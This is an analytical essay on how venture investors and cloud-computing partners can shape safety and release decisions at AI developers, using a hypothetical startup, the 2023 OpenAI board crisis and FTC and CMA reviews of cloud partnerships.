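Investors are less constrained when they vote as shareholders than when they sit on the board. The charter's drafters note that shareholders can generally use consent rights in their own economic interest, while a director must consider the company and all its shareholders. A fund may therefore veto a loan as a shareholder for selfish reasons that its director could not properly act on in a board meeting.

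Investors can now have a stronger remedy when a company ignores their veto. In a 2010 Delaware case, a company issued debt notes without the consent its charter required. The court let the notes stand because cancelling them might have bankrupted the company, and decided that money would compensate the investor. NVCA responded with optional wording that makes any act taken without the required consent void from the start. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, investors tend to have few vetoes in the seed and Series A rounds and more in later rounds, when different groups of investors may each get their own.

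### Why investors might favour an early release

These powers would matter little if investors wanted the same things as founders. One argument for expecting them to want earlier releases has four premises:

1. A venture fund makes most of its money from a few very large successes.
2. It spreads its money over many companies, so it can afford to lose any one of them.
3. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, whatever harm the company does.
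4. Releasing earlier improves the chance of a very large success.

Most startups fail, and funds count on a handful of winners to pay for the rest, which Weiss calls the bedrock of startup finance. Suppose a fund puts $4 million into each of 30 companies, and a winner returns $200 million, or 50 times the investment. Raising one company's chance of being a winner by two percentage points is then worth $4 million on average, as much as the whole stake. A fund that reasons this way will accept a considerably higher risk of failure for a slightly better chance of a huge result.

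The fourth premise is common in Silicon Valley. Fan and Nguyen quote a commentator who describes Silicon Valley's usual method as releasing consumer products as fast as possible in the hope of cornering a market.

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose no more than their stake, however much harm the company does to others. For example, early release might gain a $100 million startup $5 million but carry a 2% chance of an accident that destroys the company's whole value. The owners' expected loss is $2 million, so release is profitable for them. If the accident would also do $1 billion of harm to other people, the expected harm to them is $20 million and the company should wait, but the owners' expected loss is still $2 million.

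In general, if *G* is the gain from early release, *p* the chance of an accident, *H* the harm it does to others and *V* the value of the company, then

$$\text{owners' expected gain} = G - p \times \min(H, V)$$

$$\text{everyone's expected gain} = G - p \times H$$

This assumes that the victims receive everything the company is worth and that nobody else loses from the early release. On average, the owners gain $3 million, while everyone combined loses $15 million. Release is profitable for the owners if the chance of an accident is below 5%, but it benefits everyone combined only if the chance is below 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 5%, the owners profit from a release that should not happen. This range widens as *V* shrinks, so a small developer's owners have less reason to fear a large accident than a big company's owners do.

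### Testing the premises

Founders have limited liability too, so it doesn't give investors a reason to be less careful than founders. Suppose a founder owns 40% of the $100 million company and a fund owns 20%. The founder stands to gain $2 million from the early release, against an expected loss of $0.8 million. The fund stands to gain $1 million, against an expected loss of $0.4 million. Each stands to gain 2.5 times the expected loss, and that ratio would be the same if the founder owned the whole company. The $900 million of harm that nobody pays for is a problem with companies in general.

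Diversification makes investors and founders view the same risk differently. Economists often model caution by assuming that people care about the logarithm of their wealth, so each further dollar matters less and losing nearly everything is very bad. Suppose a founder's only wealth is a $40 million stake in the company. After an early release, the stake would have a 98% chance of being worth $42 million and a 2% chance of being worth $2 million, for an average of $41.2 million. Under the logarithmic rule, the founder would value that gamble at only about $39.5 million, less than the current $40 million, and would wait.

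If the fund has the same attitude to risk, an accident would cost it about 4% of its wealth, compared with 95% for the founder, because its $20 million stake is part of $500 million in holdings. The release has an expected gain of $0.6 million for the fund, and the logarithmic rule subtracts only about $10,000 for risk, so the fund would go ahead. If its directors had a majority and used it, they would influence this founder's decision, but not the decision of a founder who cared only about the expected gain.

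Diversification can also make a fund more careful. The NVCA agreement lets venture funds invest in a company's direct competitors, and a fund that specialises in AI may hold stakes in several similar businesses. If an accident with one company's AI tutor scared schools away from all AI tutors, the fund would lose money on each of those stakes. In the example, the fund would prefer to wait if an accident would reduce the value of its other holdings by more than $30 million.

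The search for a few large successes doesn't always favour speed either, because an accident may end later funding rounds and with them the chance of a very large success. In the example, early release stops being profitable for the owners once they have more than $250 million to lose. If the founders and investors believe that a company priced at $100 million is worth $300 million, they expect to lose $6 million by releasing early and gain only $5 million, so they would wait out of self-interest.

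Some AI companies have tried to reduce commercial pressure by capping investors' profits. Weiss also argues that a cap gives investors less reason to support stricter safety standards, which are a way of giving up money now for a larger gain later. By the same logic, an investor with no cap may be more willing to pay for stricter standards.

When a company is close to failure, its founders may want to take bigger risks than its investors do, because investors get paid first. Suppose investors paid $4 million for a fifth of a company and, if it is sold, can either get that sum back first or take a fifth of the proceeds. A buyer now offers $5 million. The alternative is a risky release that has a 30% chance of making the company worth $15 million and will otherwise leave it worthless.

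| | Sell now | Risky release (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| Founders and staff | $1 million | $3.3 million |
| Total | $5 million | $4.5 million |

The investors would take the offer, while the founders would rather release. A board with an investor majority would therefore be more cautious here, although the investors would be protecting their $4 million rather than the public.

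Some investors care about safety for its own sake. Anthropic is now very large, but it had about 40 employees when it had raised its first two big rounds, and it needed outside money to continue. Weiss reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first round ($124 million) and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led the second ($580 million), and describes both as known for urging attention to extreme risks. This is better evidence that safety-minded investors and founders choose each other than that investors change a company's decisions. Press reports attributed the founders' departure from OpenAI to their worries about how it balanced safety and profit, so they may well have made the same decisions with other investors.

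Other investors mainly want something besides financial returns, so the first premise fits them poorly. Weiss points out that large technology companies often buy shares in AI startups to get early access to technology and staff, or to create a market for their own services. The release date these companies prefer depends on what they hope to get from the startup.

The argument that investors favor haste is thus weaker than it first looks, and much of it applies to founders as well. Unlike founders, however, outside investors can spread their risk across companies, and venture funds need a few of those companies to become enormous. Investors should therefore push hardest for speed when the founders have everything to lose and the investors have little else at stake in the same market. This argument infers investors' behavior from their incentives. The venture capital research behind it covers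 startups in general and does not measure whether investors made any AI company release a system sooner.

### Formal power in practice

Court cases are good evidence that investors can take over a startup. Fan and Nguyen cite a 2007 case about NetScaler, a networking company, in which the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of the shares and a founder with 3%. In a Delaware case decided in 2018, the venture firm New Enterprise Associates had acquired more than 65% of a startup's stock and controlled its board. Neither company developed AI, and the cases don't show what investors do with a safety decision once they have control.

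The best-known boardroom dispute in AI was at a much larger company, OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and its job was to further the nonprofit's mission of safe and widely beneficial AI, not to serve investors. Fan and Nguyen recount that within a day, sources reported pressure from investors and employees to bring Altman back. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Altman returned within the week.

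Safety may not have been the issue. The directors' public complaint was about candour, while one source blamed a split between supporters of commercial products and supporters of the nonprofit's mission. In their letter, the employees rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety.

None of these cases shows an investor using a vote or veto to change a safety decision at a small AI developer. Such a case could easily stay hidden, because companies normally settle disputes like OpenAI's privately, as Fan and Nguyen observe. OpenAI's investors had no board vote, so any effect they had on Altman's return came from informal leverage, the power to withhold something a company needs.

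## How the threat to withhold money changes a safety decision

An investor with no vote or veto can still decline to fund the next stage of a company's work, and for a developer with nine months of cash, that possibility may matter more than anything in its charter.

Venture funds usually invest in stages. A fund that expects to put $6 million into a startup might pay $2 million now and decide about the other $4 million in 18 months. If half of such startups do badly in that time and the fund withholds the second payment from those, it saves an average of $2 million per startup. Founders accept staged financing partly because later shares usually sell at a higher price, which lets founders keep more of the company.

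Staging also gives the fund more power as the company's cash runs down. Weiss quotes the finance scholar William Sahlman, who called it "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist". A fund can require a change of strategy before it makes its next payment, and Weiss suggests that a greedy fund could demand the early release of an unsafe product. He describes this as a possibility, not as something a particular investor did.

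### Why one refusal warns off others

Founders can look for money elsewhere, but a new investor will want to know why the old one stopped investing. Founders know far more than outsiders about how well their technology works. Existing investors learn some of this through their involvement in the company and use it to decide whether to invest again. Other investors may therefore see a refusal as an informed judgment about the company.

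Suppose a new investor thinks Pellam is equally likely to be a good business worth $30 million or a weak one worth $2 million. On average that makes it worth $16 million. Suppose also that existing investors abandon 10% of good businesses and 70% of weak ones. Once the new investor learns that Pellam's main backer has refused to continue, the chance that Pellam is a good business falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 12.5\%$$

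and its average value falls to $5.5 million. The refusal has wiped out about two-thirds of the price, even if the real reason for it was a quarrel over the release date. Pellam's founders can explain that, but founders of weak businesses have explanations too. The effect is much smaller if the backer is a seed fund that never invests in later rounds, because its absence is then no surprise.

### Weiss's bargaining example

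Weiss uses an example to show how the threat works on someone with good intentions. The person in control of a startup wants only to do as much good for society as possible. The startup's first product has a net social value of *V*, meaning the good it does minus the harm. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product somewhat less profitable. The startup depends on a single investor, who doesn't care about social value and threatens to cut off all funding unless the product comes out immediately. Without funding, the company closes and the product is worth 0 to society because nobody gets it.

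Call the value of the feature *s*. Left alone, the controller builds the feature and releases the product if *V* + *s* is above 0. Under the threat, the controller can only release the product without the feature, which is worth *V*, or close. The threat therefore costs society

$$L = \max(V + s,\ 0) - \max(V,\ 0)$$

This equals *s* if *V* is above 0, *V* + *s* if *V* lies between −*s* and 0, and nothing if *V* + *s* is below 0. Weiss's three cases, with *s* = 10, agree:

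| *V* | Without the threat | With the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Releases with the feature (15) | Releases without it (5) | 10 |
| −5 | Releases with the feature (5) | Closes (0) | 5 |
| −15 | Doesn't release (0) | Closes (0) | 0 |

The controller doesn't release anything that does more harm than good in any of these cases. When *V* is 5, the public gets a useful product that is less safe than it should be, and when *V* is −5, the public loses a product that could have been useful. Weiss concludes that a controller who gives in to an investor isn't necessarily corrupt or insincere.

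Most founders also want their company to survive for its own sake, which changes the results. Suppose they would accept up to 8 units of social harm to keep it alive (an assumption Weiss does not make). When *V* is −5, they now release the product without the feature. The public loses 10 instead of 5, and the product on sale is harmful. When *V* is −15, the threat helps, because founders who would otherwise have released the product with the feature, at a net harm of 5, close the company instead.

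Weiss argues that only a safety "fundamentalist", someone determined to minimise risk whatever the consequences, would be completely immune to pressure, and that society would be worse off with such a person in control. When *V* is 5, a fundamentalist would close the company and society would lose 15. But this calculation assumes that the investor makes the threat whoever the controller is. An investor who is sure that the controller will refuse has nothing to gain by making the threat, and loses its stake if it carries it out. A known fundamentalist might therefore receive fewer threats, which could make fundamentalism less harmful than Weiss suggests.

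### Other money and more time

Weiss's controller has no outside option, which is the best alternative a developer has if a funder withdraws. To add one to his example, suppose the controller can replace the investor's money, but doing so reduces social value by *c* because the search takes months of work or the new money pays for a smaller product. If *V* is above 0, refusing the investor's demand is worth *V* + *s* − *c* and giving in is worth *V*, so the controller should refuse when *c* is less than *s*.

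With *V* = 5 and *s* = 10, the controller refuses if finding other money costs 4, and society loses 4. If it costs 12, the controller gives in and society loses 10. When *V* is between −*s* and 0, the controller refuses if *c* is less than *V* + *s* and otherwise closes. The loss is always the smaller of *c* and *L*, so even an unsuccessful threat can cause a large loss.

An existing investor is particularly dangerous here because its refusal also raises *c* by discouraging the people the founders would turn to next. If it has a veto over new shares, it can raise *c* further. Weiss cites research which found that the availability of venture money also significantly affects the price and other terms of a deal. The same demand from an investor may therefore succeed when venture money is scarce but fail when it is plentiful.

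A larger cash reserve mainly reduces *c*. If Pellam's investor threatens to pull out now, with nine months of cash left, the founders can spend three months fixing the picture feature and then five raising money. If the threat comes when Pellam has seven months of cash left, it will run out a month before the founders can finish the same plan.

The refusal may also slow the search for funding. If the next round takes eight months instead of five, Pellam needs eleven months of cash, or $2.75 million, and has only $2.25 million. Cutting its monthly loss from $250,000 to $200,000 would make the cash last just over eleven months, but this only helps if Pellam keeps the engineer who is fixing the fault. To protect a safety decision, a reserve therefore has to cover both the fix and a slower funding round. A fund that pays in stages has a reason not to provide that much at once.

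If the company has enough money in reserve, the controller can finish the feature before it runs out. The investor can then fund a product that already has the feature or fund nothing, so the threat can no longer change the design. The company can still fail later if the investor withholds the money and nobody else invests.

### When the threat is weak

The investor usually loses money too if the company closes. Suppose Pellam's investor owns shares that will be worth $3 million if it pays another $1 million and waits for the fix, and nothing if Pellam closes. Paying leaves the investor $2 million better off than refusing, so a threat to refuse looks like a bluff. The threat is more believable if the investor could turn the $1 million into more than $3 million elsewhere. A fund with 30 companies might also let one close to show the other 29 that it carries out its threats, although a reputation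 for abandoning companies could drive away good founders.

The controller doesn't know which kind of investor this is. If *q* is the chance that the investor will carry out the threat, and there is no other money, refusing is worth (1 − *q*)(*V* + *s*) on average. For a product with *V* above 0, the controller should refuse if

$$q < \frac{s}{V + s}$$

With *s* = 10, a controller whose product is worth 5 should refuse unless the chance that the threat is real is more than two in three. If the product is worth 50, the controller should give in when that chance is more than one in six. People who believe their product will do enormous good are therefore easier to push into leaving out a safety feature, because they think closure would be a greater loss.

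The investor may not know that the filter exists. Weiss notes that founders' information advantage is greatest before there is a product, when outsiders can verify hardly anything about its risks. An investor who doesn't know about the filter cannot ask Pellam to drop it, and the founders could build it as part of ordinary engineering. But Pellam could still drop the filter to meet a deadline, and an investor who cannot tell whether a delay is due to safety work or a product that doesn't work may be less patient.

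Founders can also threaten to leave. Early investors often choose a startup for its team, and Weiss points out that they may be left with an empty shell if a key founder goes. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025) describes how Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines, an AI lab he had co-founded, for Meta soon after investors had put $2 billion into the lab. Axios doesn't attribute his move to a safety dispute, but it shows that even very large investors may be able to do little when a founder gets a good enough offer elsewhere.

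This kind of power is unevenly spread. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's account of AI financing, reports that standard terms, including vetoes that favour investors, are still the norm outside the most competitive deals. It also reports that terms from prominent deals tend to spread to other companies, but Pellam's founders probably can't count on that. If they left over the picture feature, the investor might hire someone else to release it, so the threat works only if the company needs them.

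Finally, the feature may help sell the product, and then the investor has no reason to oppose it. Weiss's example rules this out by assuming that the feature reduces profit, but elsewhere he describes safety features that pay for themselves by preventing lawsuits, bad publicity or attention from regulators. Suppose an incident would cost Pellam $10 million in school contracts, and the three-month fix costs $750,000. If the fix lowers the chance of an incident from 12% to 2%, it saves $1 million on average, and a patient investor should want it. If it lowers the chance only to 7%, it saves $500,000, and an investor interested only in profit would rather skip it. An investor who needs good news before the next funding round may object in both cases, because Pellam would have to pay for the fix before it saved any money.

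### OpenAI in November 2023

At OpenAI, a far larger company than Pellam, informal leverage led the directors to reverse their dismissal of Sam Altman despite their formal control. OpenAI couldn't pay for its own growth either. Microsoft had funded it in stages, with $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that OpenAI also trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres.

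The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had no warning (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff.

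On Saturday, Fortune (2023) relayed a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. Another outlet reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and then wavered. Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman* reports that Altman was considering a new company and that the investor Vinod Khosla said publicly that his firm would back him in whatever he did next.

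By Monday Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that venture funds feared their shares would become worthless and were considering legal action. On 21 November, four days after dismissing Altman, the board decided to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

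The directors still had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but they had no other staff to run the company. The employees could go to Microsoft, so they had little to lose by carrying out their threat to leave. Microsoft would also have lost less than other investors if OpenAI had collapsed. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position in the technology would have survived: "It all just doesn't disappear." The venture funds had no such protection, which may be why they talked about suing.

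It is hard to tell how much each of these pressures mattered because they came together. The reported plan to withhold computing was not carried out, and the staff letter might have been enough without it. The case is good evidence that outsiders and employees can overturn a board's decision without a vote, but weaker evidence about staged financing, because the most visible threat was the loss of staff, not of the next payment. At a company like Pellam, whose ten employees don't have a standing job offer from Microsoft, a funder would probably hold more of the power and could use it in a private phone call.

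Microsoft also had some say in who joined the new board. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later became a director. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

### Was safety the cause?

Fan and Nguyen mention AI safety concerns as a rationale offered for the dismissal. But the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's summary of the firm's findings. According to the same summary, the firm also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise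 the company.

WilmerHale worked for a committee of OpenAI's board after most of the directors who had dismissed Altman were replaced, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. But those directors' later testimony mostly supports the finding about trust. They testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Newsday (2026) reports that Helen Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he was honest and, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, that he had not tried to deceive the board.

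If directors can't trust what the chief executive tells them, they can't check whether the company has tested its models. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors but depended on management keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she doubted whether the board had meaningful oversight when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags. Musk's lawyer also claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one.

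The trial did not settle these claims because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026). On the available evidence, distrust of Altman was the immediate cause of his dismissal, and safety was one of the reasons the distrust mattered.

The directors were choosing who would run the company, not whether to test or release a particular model. Any effect of their defeat on later safety decisions is hard to trace. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. The old board might have prevented this, but Campbell also described a longer shift from research to commercial products during her years there.

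## Cloud companies that invest in a developer and supply its computing

In 2023 Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI in more ways than an ordinary investor could, because it also ran the data centres OpenAI relied on and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers. A small developer can end up in the same position with a much smaller deal. An investor who supplies only money can refuse to join the next funding round, but a partner that also supplies computing and sells the product can ration processors or stop promoting the product as well. The developer may then have to replace its investor, supplier and seller at the same time, and it is dependent on the partner if it could not survive doing so.

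### What it would cost Pellam to leave

Suppose a cloud company buys $3 million of new shares in Pellam. It pays $1 million in cash and $2 million in credits, which are prepaid computing that Pellam can use only in that company's data centres. The credits cover Pellam's computing costs of $90,000 a month, so its monthly cash loss falls from $250,000 to $160,000, and its $3.25 million in cash lasts about 20 months instead of 13.

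The cost of leaving, *c*, has three main parts:

$$c = K + M + S$$

*K* is the value of the unused credits, *M* is the cost of moving to another supplier, and *S* is the sales Pellam would lose because the partner no longer offers its product. After ten months Pellam would have $1.1 million of credits left. If moving takes two engineers four months and costs $120,000, and the partner's online marketplace brings in $240,000 a year, leaving the partner would cost $1.46 million. Pellam would have $1.65 million in the bank. The three-month delay to fix the picture feature now uses $480,000 in cash. Pellam could afford the delay, but not both the delay and the loss of the partner.

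When a cloud company gives a developer computing credits, the developer has less to lose from a break with the company as it spends them. But switching to another supplier tends to get harder, because the developer's engineers build more and more around one supplier's tools, so the cloud company may keep its influence after the credits run out.

Credits also make some tests look cheaper than others. The founders could use them to run a night of automated tests in which one model tries to trick another, but they would need cash to hire outside testers, who charge $80,000. If the founders would have hired the testers after receiving the whole $3 million in cash, the partner has influenced the decision through a term that doesn't mention testing.

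The partner risks less than $3 million. If it spends 60 cents to provide each dollar of computing, it has paid $2.2 million for its shares. It would therefore lose less than a venture fund if Pellam closed, which makes a threat to walk away more believable.

### What the FTC found in three large partnerships

The best evidence on such contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. It examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger than Pellam. The FTC staff chose these partnerships because they were the biggest, and caution that other deals may have different terms.

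Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions and hand over documents, even when it isn't investigating a particular offence. It sent orders to all five companies in January 2024 and received material until September. To protect trade secrets, it blacked out or anonymised much of what it published, so readers often can't tell which partnership had a given contract term.

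In each deal the developer promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. FTC staff call this circular spending and collected the publicly reported figures:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment that came with the latest $4 billion |
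| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and the cloud contract. The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

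The investors also had rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits. According to press reports, Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were capped at $92 billion. Weiss argues that such caps are easy to get around because an investor can also earn money by doing business with the company. A cloud company that has reached its cap still earns more each time customers use the model on its machines.

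Leaving a cloud provider was difficult for technical as well as contractual reasons. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving its work to Microsoft's machines 17 months later. Amazon and Google rent out AI chips of their own design but don't sell them, so a developer that has written its software for those chips has to change both chips and cloud provider if it leaves.

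### How these terms could reach a safety decision

At least one partnership had what negotiators call a parity clause. The developer could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better model for its own customers. Under such a clause, Pellam could no longer try the picture feature on 200 of its own users and watch for failures before offering it to schools through the partner. The clause could also delay a release if the partner takes a month to check new products before listing them.

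Some partners could advise the developer's executives, and at least one had a right to advance notice of important decisions. One partnership gave the cloud company input on a subject that the FTC redacted. If Pellam had to give notice before it postponed the picture feature, the partner could object while the founders were still deciding. According to FTC staff, these rights differed in how far they could affect a developer's daily work, and partners used them to varying degrees.

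Partners also learned a lot about the developers' business. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and news about customers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. A partner that sees Pellam's revenue every week would notice a postponed launch much sooner than an investor who gets quarterly accounts.

Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's models and methods, sometimes with the right to sell products based on them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, staff, computing and data to continue the work on its own. If Pellam switched off its characters because they were encouraging learners to hurt themselves, a partner with a broad enough licence could keep offering them.

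All these effects on safety are inferences from the terms. The FTC was studying competition and did not ask about safety by name in its orders. It did ask how far each company influenced its partner's decisions to launch, develop or discontinue products, give customers access to them, and hire staff. Many safety decisions fall under those headings. The published findings describe rights that might let a cloud company influence a developer, but give no example of such a right changing a test, a restriction or a release date for safety reasons.

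The staff did not claim to have analysed the partnerships' legality or economic effects either. The law firm Troutman (2025) considers the report's significance uncertain because the Trump administration appears to be changing the FTC's enforcement priorities.

### The British test of "material influence"

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains some control over another, so it had to ask whether cloud companies could influence developers. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, which is the ability to affect the other company's policy in the market, including its strategic direction and commercial goals.

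Material influence can come from votes, board seats or other arrangements, such as a loan that the lender could threaten to withdraw. The CMA had spent several years testing the concept on minority shareholdings, according to the law firm Weil, and the AI cases gave it a chance to consider contracts. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA accepted that a contract for computing or distribution may be enough if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can materially influence its commercial policy. It looked for exclusivity and for terms that limit how the developer may sell its technology.

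Even with a finding of material influence, the CMA could review a deal in 2024 only if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million, or if the two companies together had at least 25% of some UK market and the deal had increased their share. In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million, and a new test began to cover some deals in which one company alone has a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million.

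| Partnership | Decision | Material influence | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Not found | Potential stake below 1%, no board seat or veto, most computing from elsewhere, non-exclusive distribution |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Turnover and market share too small |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Not found | Non-voting shares, no board seat, consultation rights like those of other investors, no sign of it in internal documents |

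Mistral, a French company that was about a year old at the time, comes closest of these developers to being small. Microsoft had lent it €15 million, as part of a €120 million fundraising, through bonds that would turn into shares in a later round. Mistral had agreed to use Microsoft's computing and to offer its main commercial models on Microsoft's cloud, but its models were also available through Amazon and on its own platform. The terms didn't require Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for any course of action. Pellam, which has one cloud supplier and credits it can't spend anywhere else, would look considerably more dependent.

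The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) was in a sense a clearance, as some press coverage treated it, but it left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, was its main cloud provider, and could advise its management on significant business issues. The CMA said such rights could, in principle, contribute to material influence. It didn't have to decide whether they did because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and it found no market in which the two companies together had a 25% share.

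The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google supplied Anthropic with computing, money and distribution, and had consultation rights. The authority weighed all of these together and read a large volume of the two companies' internal documents. A Google spokesperson told TechRepublic in *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* that Anthropic was free to use several cloud providers, and did.

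The CMA looked at two other Microsoft deals. In July 2024 it opened an inquiry into Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, and has since closed the inquiry. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under merger law (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023).

### Influence that the test would miss

The CMA asked whether a cloud company could steer a developer's commercial policy, but a partner can influence a single safety decision without that much power. Suppose the partner's sales manager tells Pellam's founders that the picture feature would make a good demonstration at a trade fair in three weeks, and the founders cut testing from six weeks to two. Pellam still sets its own strategy and can sell to whomever it likes, so the partner's influence on this decision could easily fall short of the legal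 test for material influence.

Conversely, it would be a mistake to assume that a cloud company that passes the test has changed any safety decisions, because the test is about the ability to influence.

One passage in the CMA's guidance describes something close to counterfactual influence. When the CMA assesses an investor's shareholding, it may consider whether the company would be less keen on a strategy because it expects the strategy to cause conflict with that investor. Pellam's founders would be thinking this way if they dropped the six-week test before anyone had objected. However, the CMA applies the idea to business strategies, and founders may never write down why they dropped a test.

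Regulators can also be slow to learn the terms. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter, a private agreement alongside the main contracts, which the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA found out about them in April 2024, only because it was looking into Amazon's partnership with the same developer.

Small developers may not get even this much scrutiny. Pellam's revenue is so low that in 2024 a cloud company with no rival product could probably have taken complete control of it without giving the CMA grounds to review the deal. The test added in 2025 can apply even when the two companies don't compete, so it might let the CMA review such a deal if the buyer is large enough.

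### Hiring the founders and licensing the model

Some cloud companies have paid to license a startup's technology and hired its leading staff without buying the startup, which remains a separate company. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept in June, and Google in August with Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters much as Pellam's learners do.

Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI. Noam Shazeer, Character.AI's chief executive, became a vice president at Google and one of three people leading work on Gemini, the company's main family of models. FTC staff cite a Wall Street Journal report that put the price of the Character.AI deal at $2.7 billion. The staff were interested in these deals mainly because they might concentrate scarce talent in a few firms, and did not study what happened to the safety of the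 startups' products.

In a hypothetical version of the same deal at Pellam, a cloud company licenses the tutor's model and hires both founders and the three best engineers. This leaves five people to run an app that ten used to run, and they drop the six-week test because none of them knows how to fix what it might find. The cloud company never asked for less testing, and nobody intended it, but the terms of the deal still influenced the decision, because Pellam would have tested if those terms had allowed the engineers to stay.

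The possibility of such a deal may also affect earlier decisions. If Pellam's founders hope a cloud company will hire them, they may value impressive technology and fast-growing use over a product they can sell safely for ten years. If they expect the buyer to look for unresolved incidents, they may be more careful. Comparing the product just before and just after the deal would miss any such influence, because it comes before the contract.

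A partner can know about harm without influencing the developer's decisions. Suppose the cloud company's engineers had read the conversation in which a character encouraged a learner to hurt herself, and had kept quiet while Pellam left the characters running. Many people would blame the engineers, but if Pellam's founders would have done the same with a partner that knew nothing, the engineers' knowledge did not affect the decision. To show influence at Character.AI or Inflection, a researcher would need evidence that staff there changed a safeguard or a release because of what Google or Microsoft had asked for, offered or seemed likely to do. An internal warning at Google about the dangers of chatbots would show only what Google knew.

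### Security help and sales pressure

A cloud partner may well make a small developer safer. It has security engineers that Pellam could never afford and has seen other companies' products fail. In the partnerships the FTC studied, developers met regularly with their partners' technical staff to solve problems that were delaying their work. At least one arrangement let employees of one company work inside the other. Cloud companies also learned how their partners tested models, so their engineers could have noticed weak tests. Microsoft advertises content filtering as a feature of the OpenAI models it hosts, and Pellam could use a similar filter without building one.

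When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a company spokesperson said that regular meetings would strengthen cooperation on safety and security. This shows that the companies saw safety as a proper subject for a partnership, but not that the meetings changed anything. The 2021 survey found a link between sharing data with technology firms and having ethics principles, which fits this view, but it is unclear which came first.

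Large companies also have more to lose from an accident. Suppose the cloud company's 15% stake in Pellam is worth $3 million. Releasing the picture feature early would add $1 million to Pellam's value. The cloud company would gain $200,000, made up of $150,000 from its stake and $50,000 in cloud profits. Early release would also carry a 2% chance of an accident that would destroy Pellam. If nobody connected the accident with the cloud company, its expected loss would be $60,000 and it would favour early release. If the accident would also lose it $20 million in business from other schools, its expected loss would be $460,000 and it would prefer to wait.

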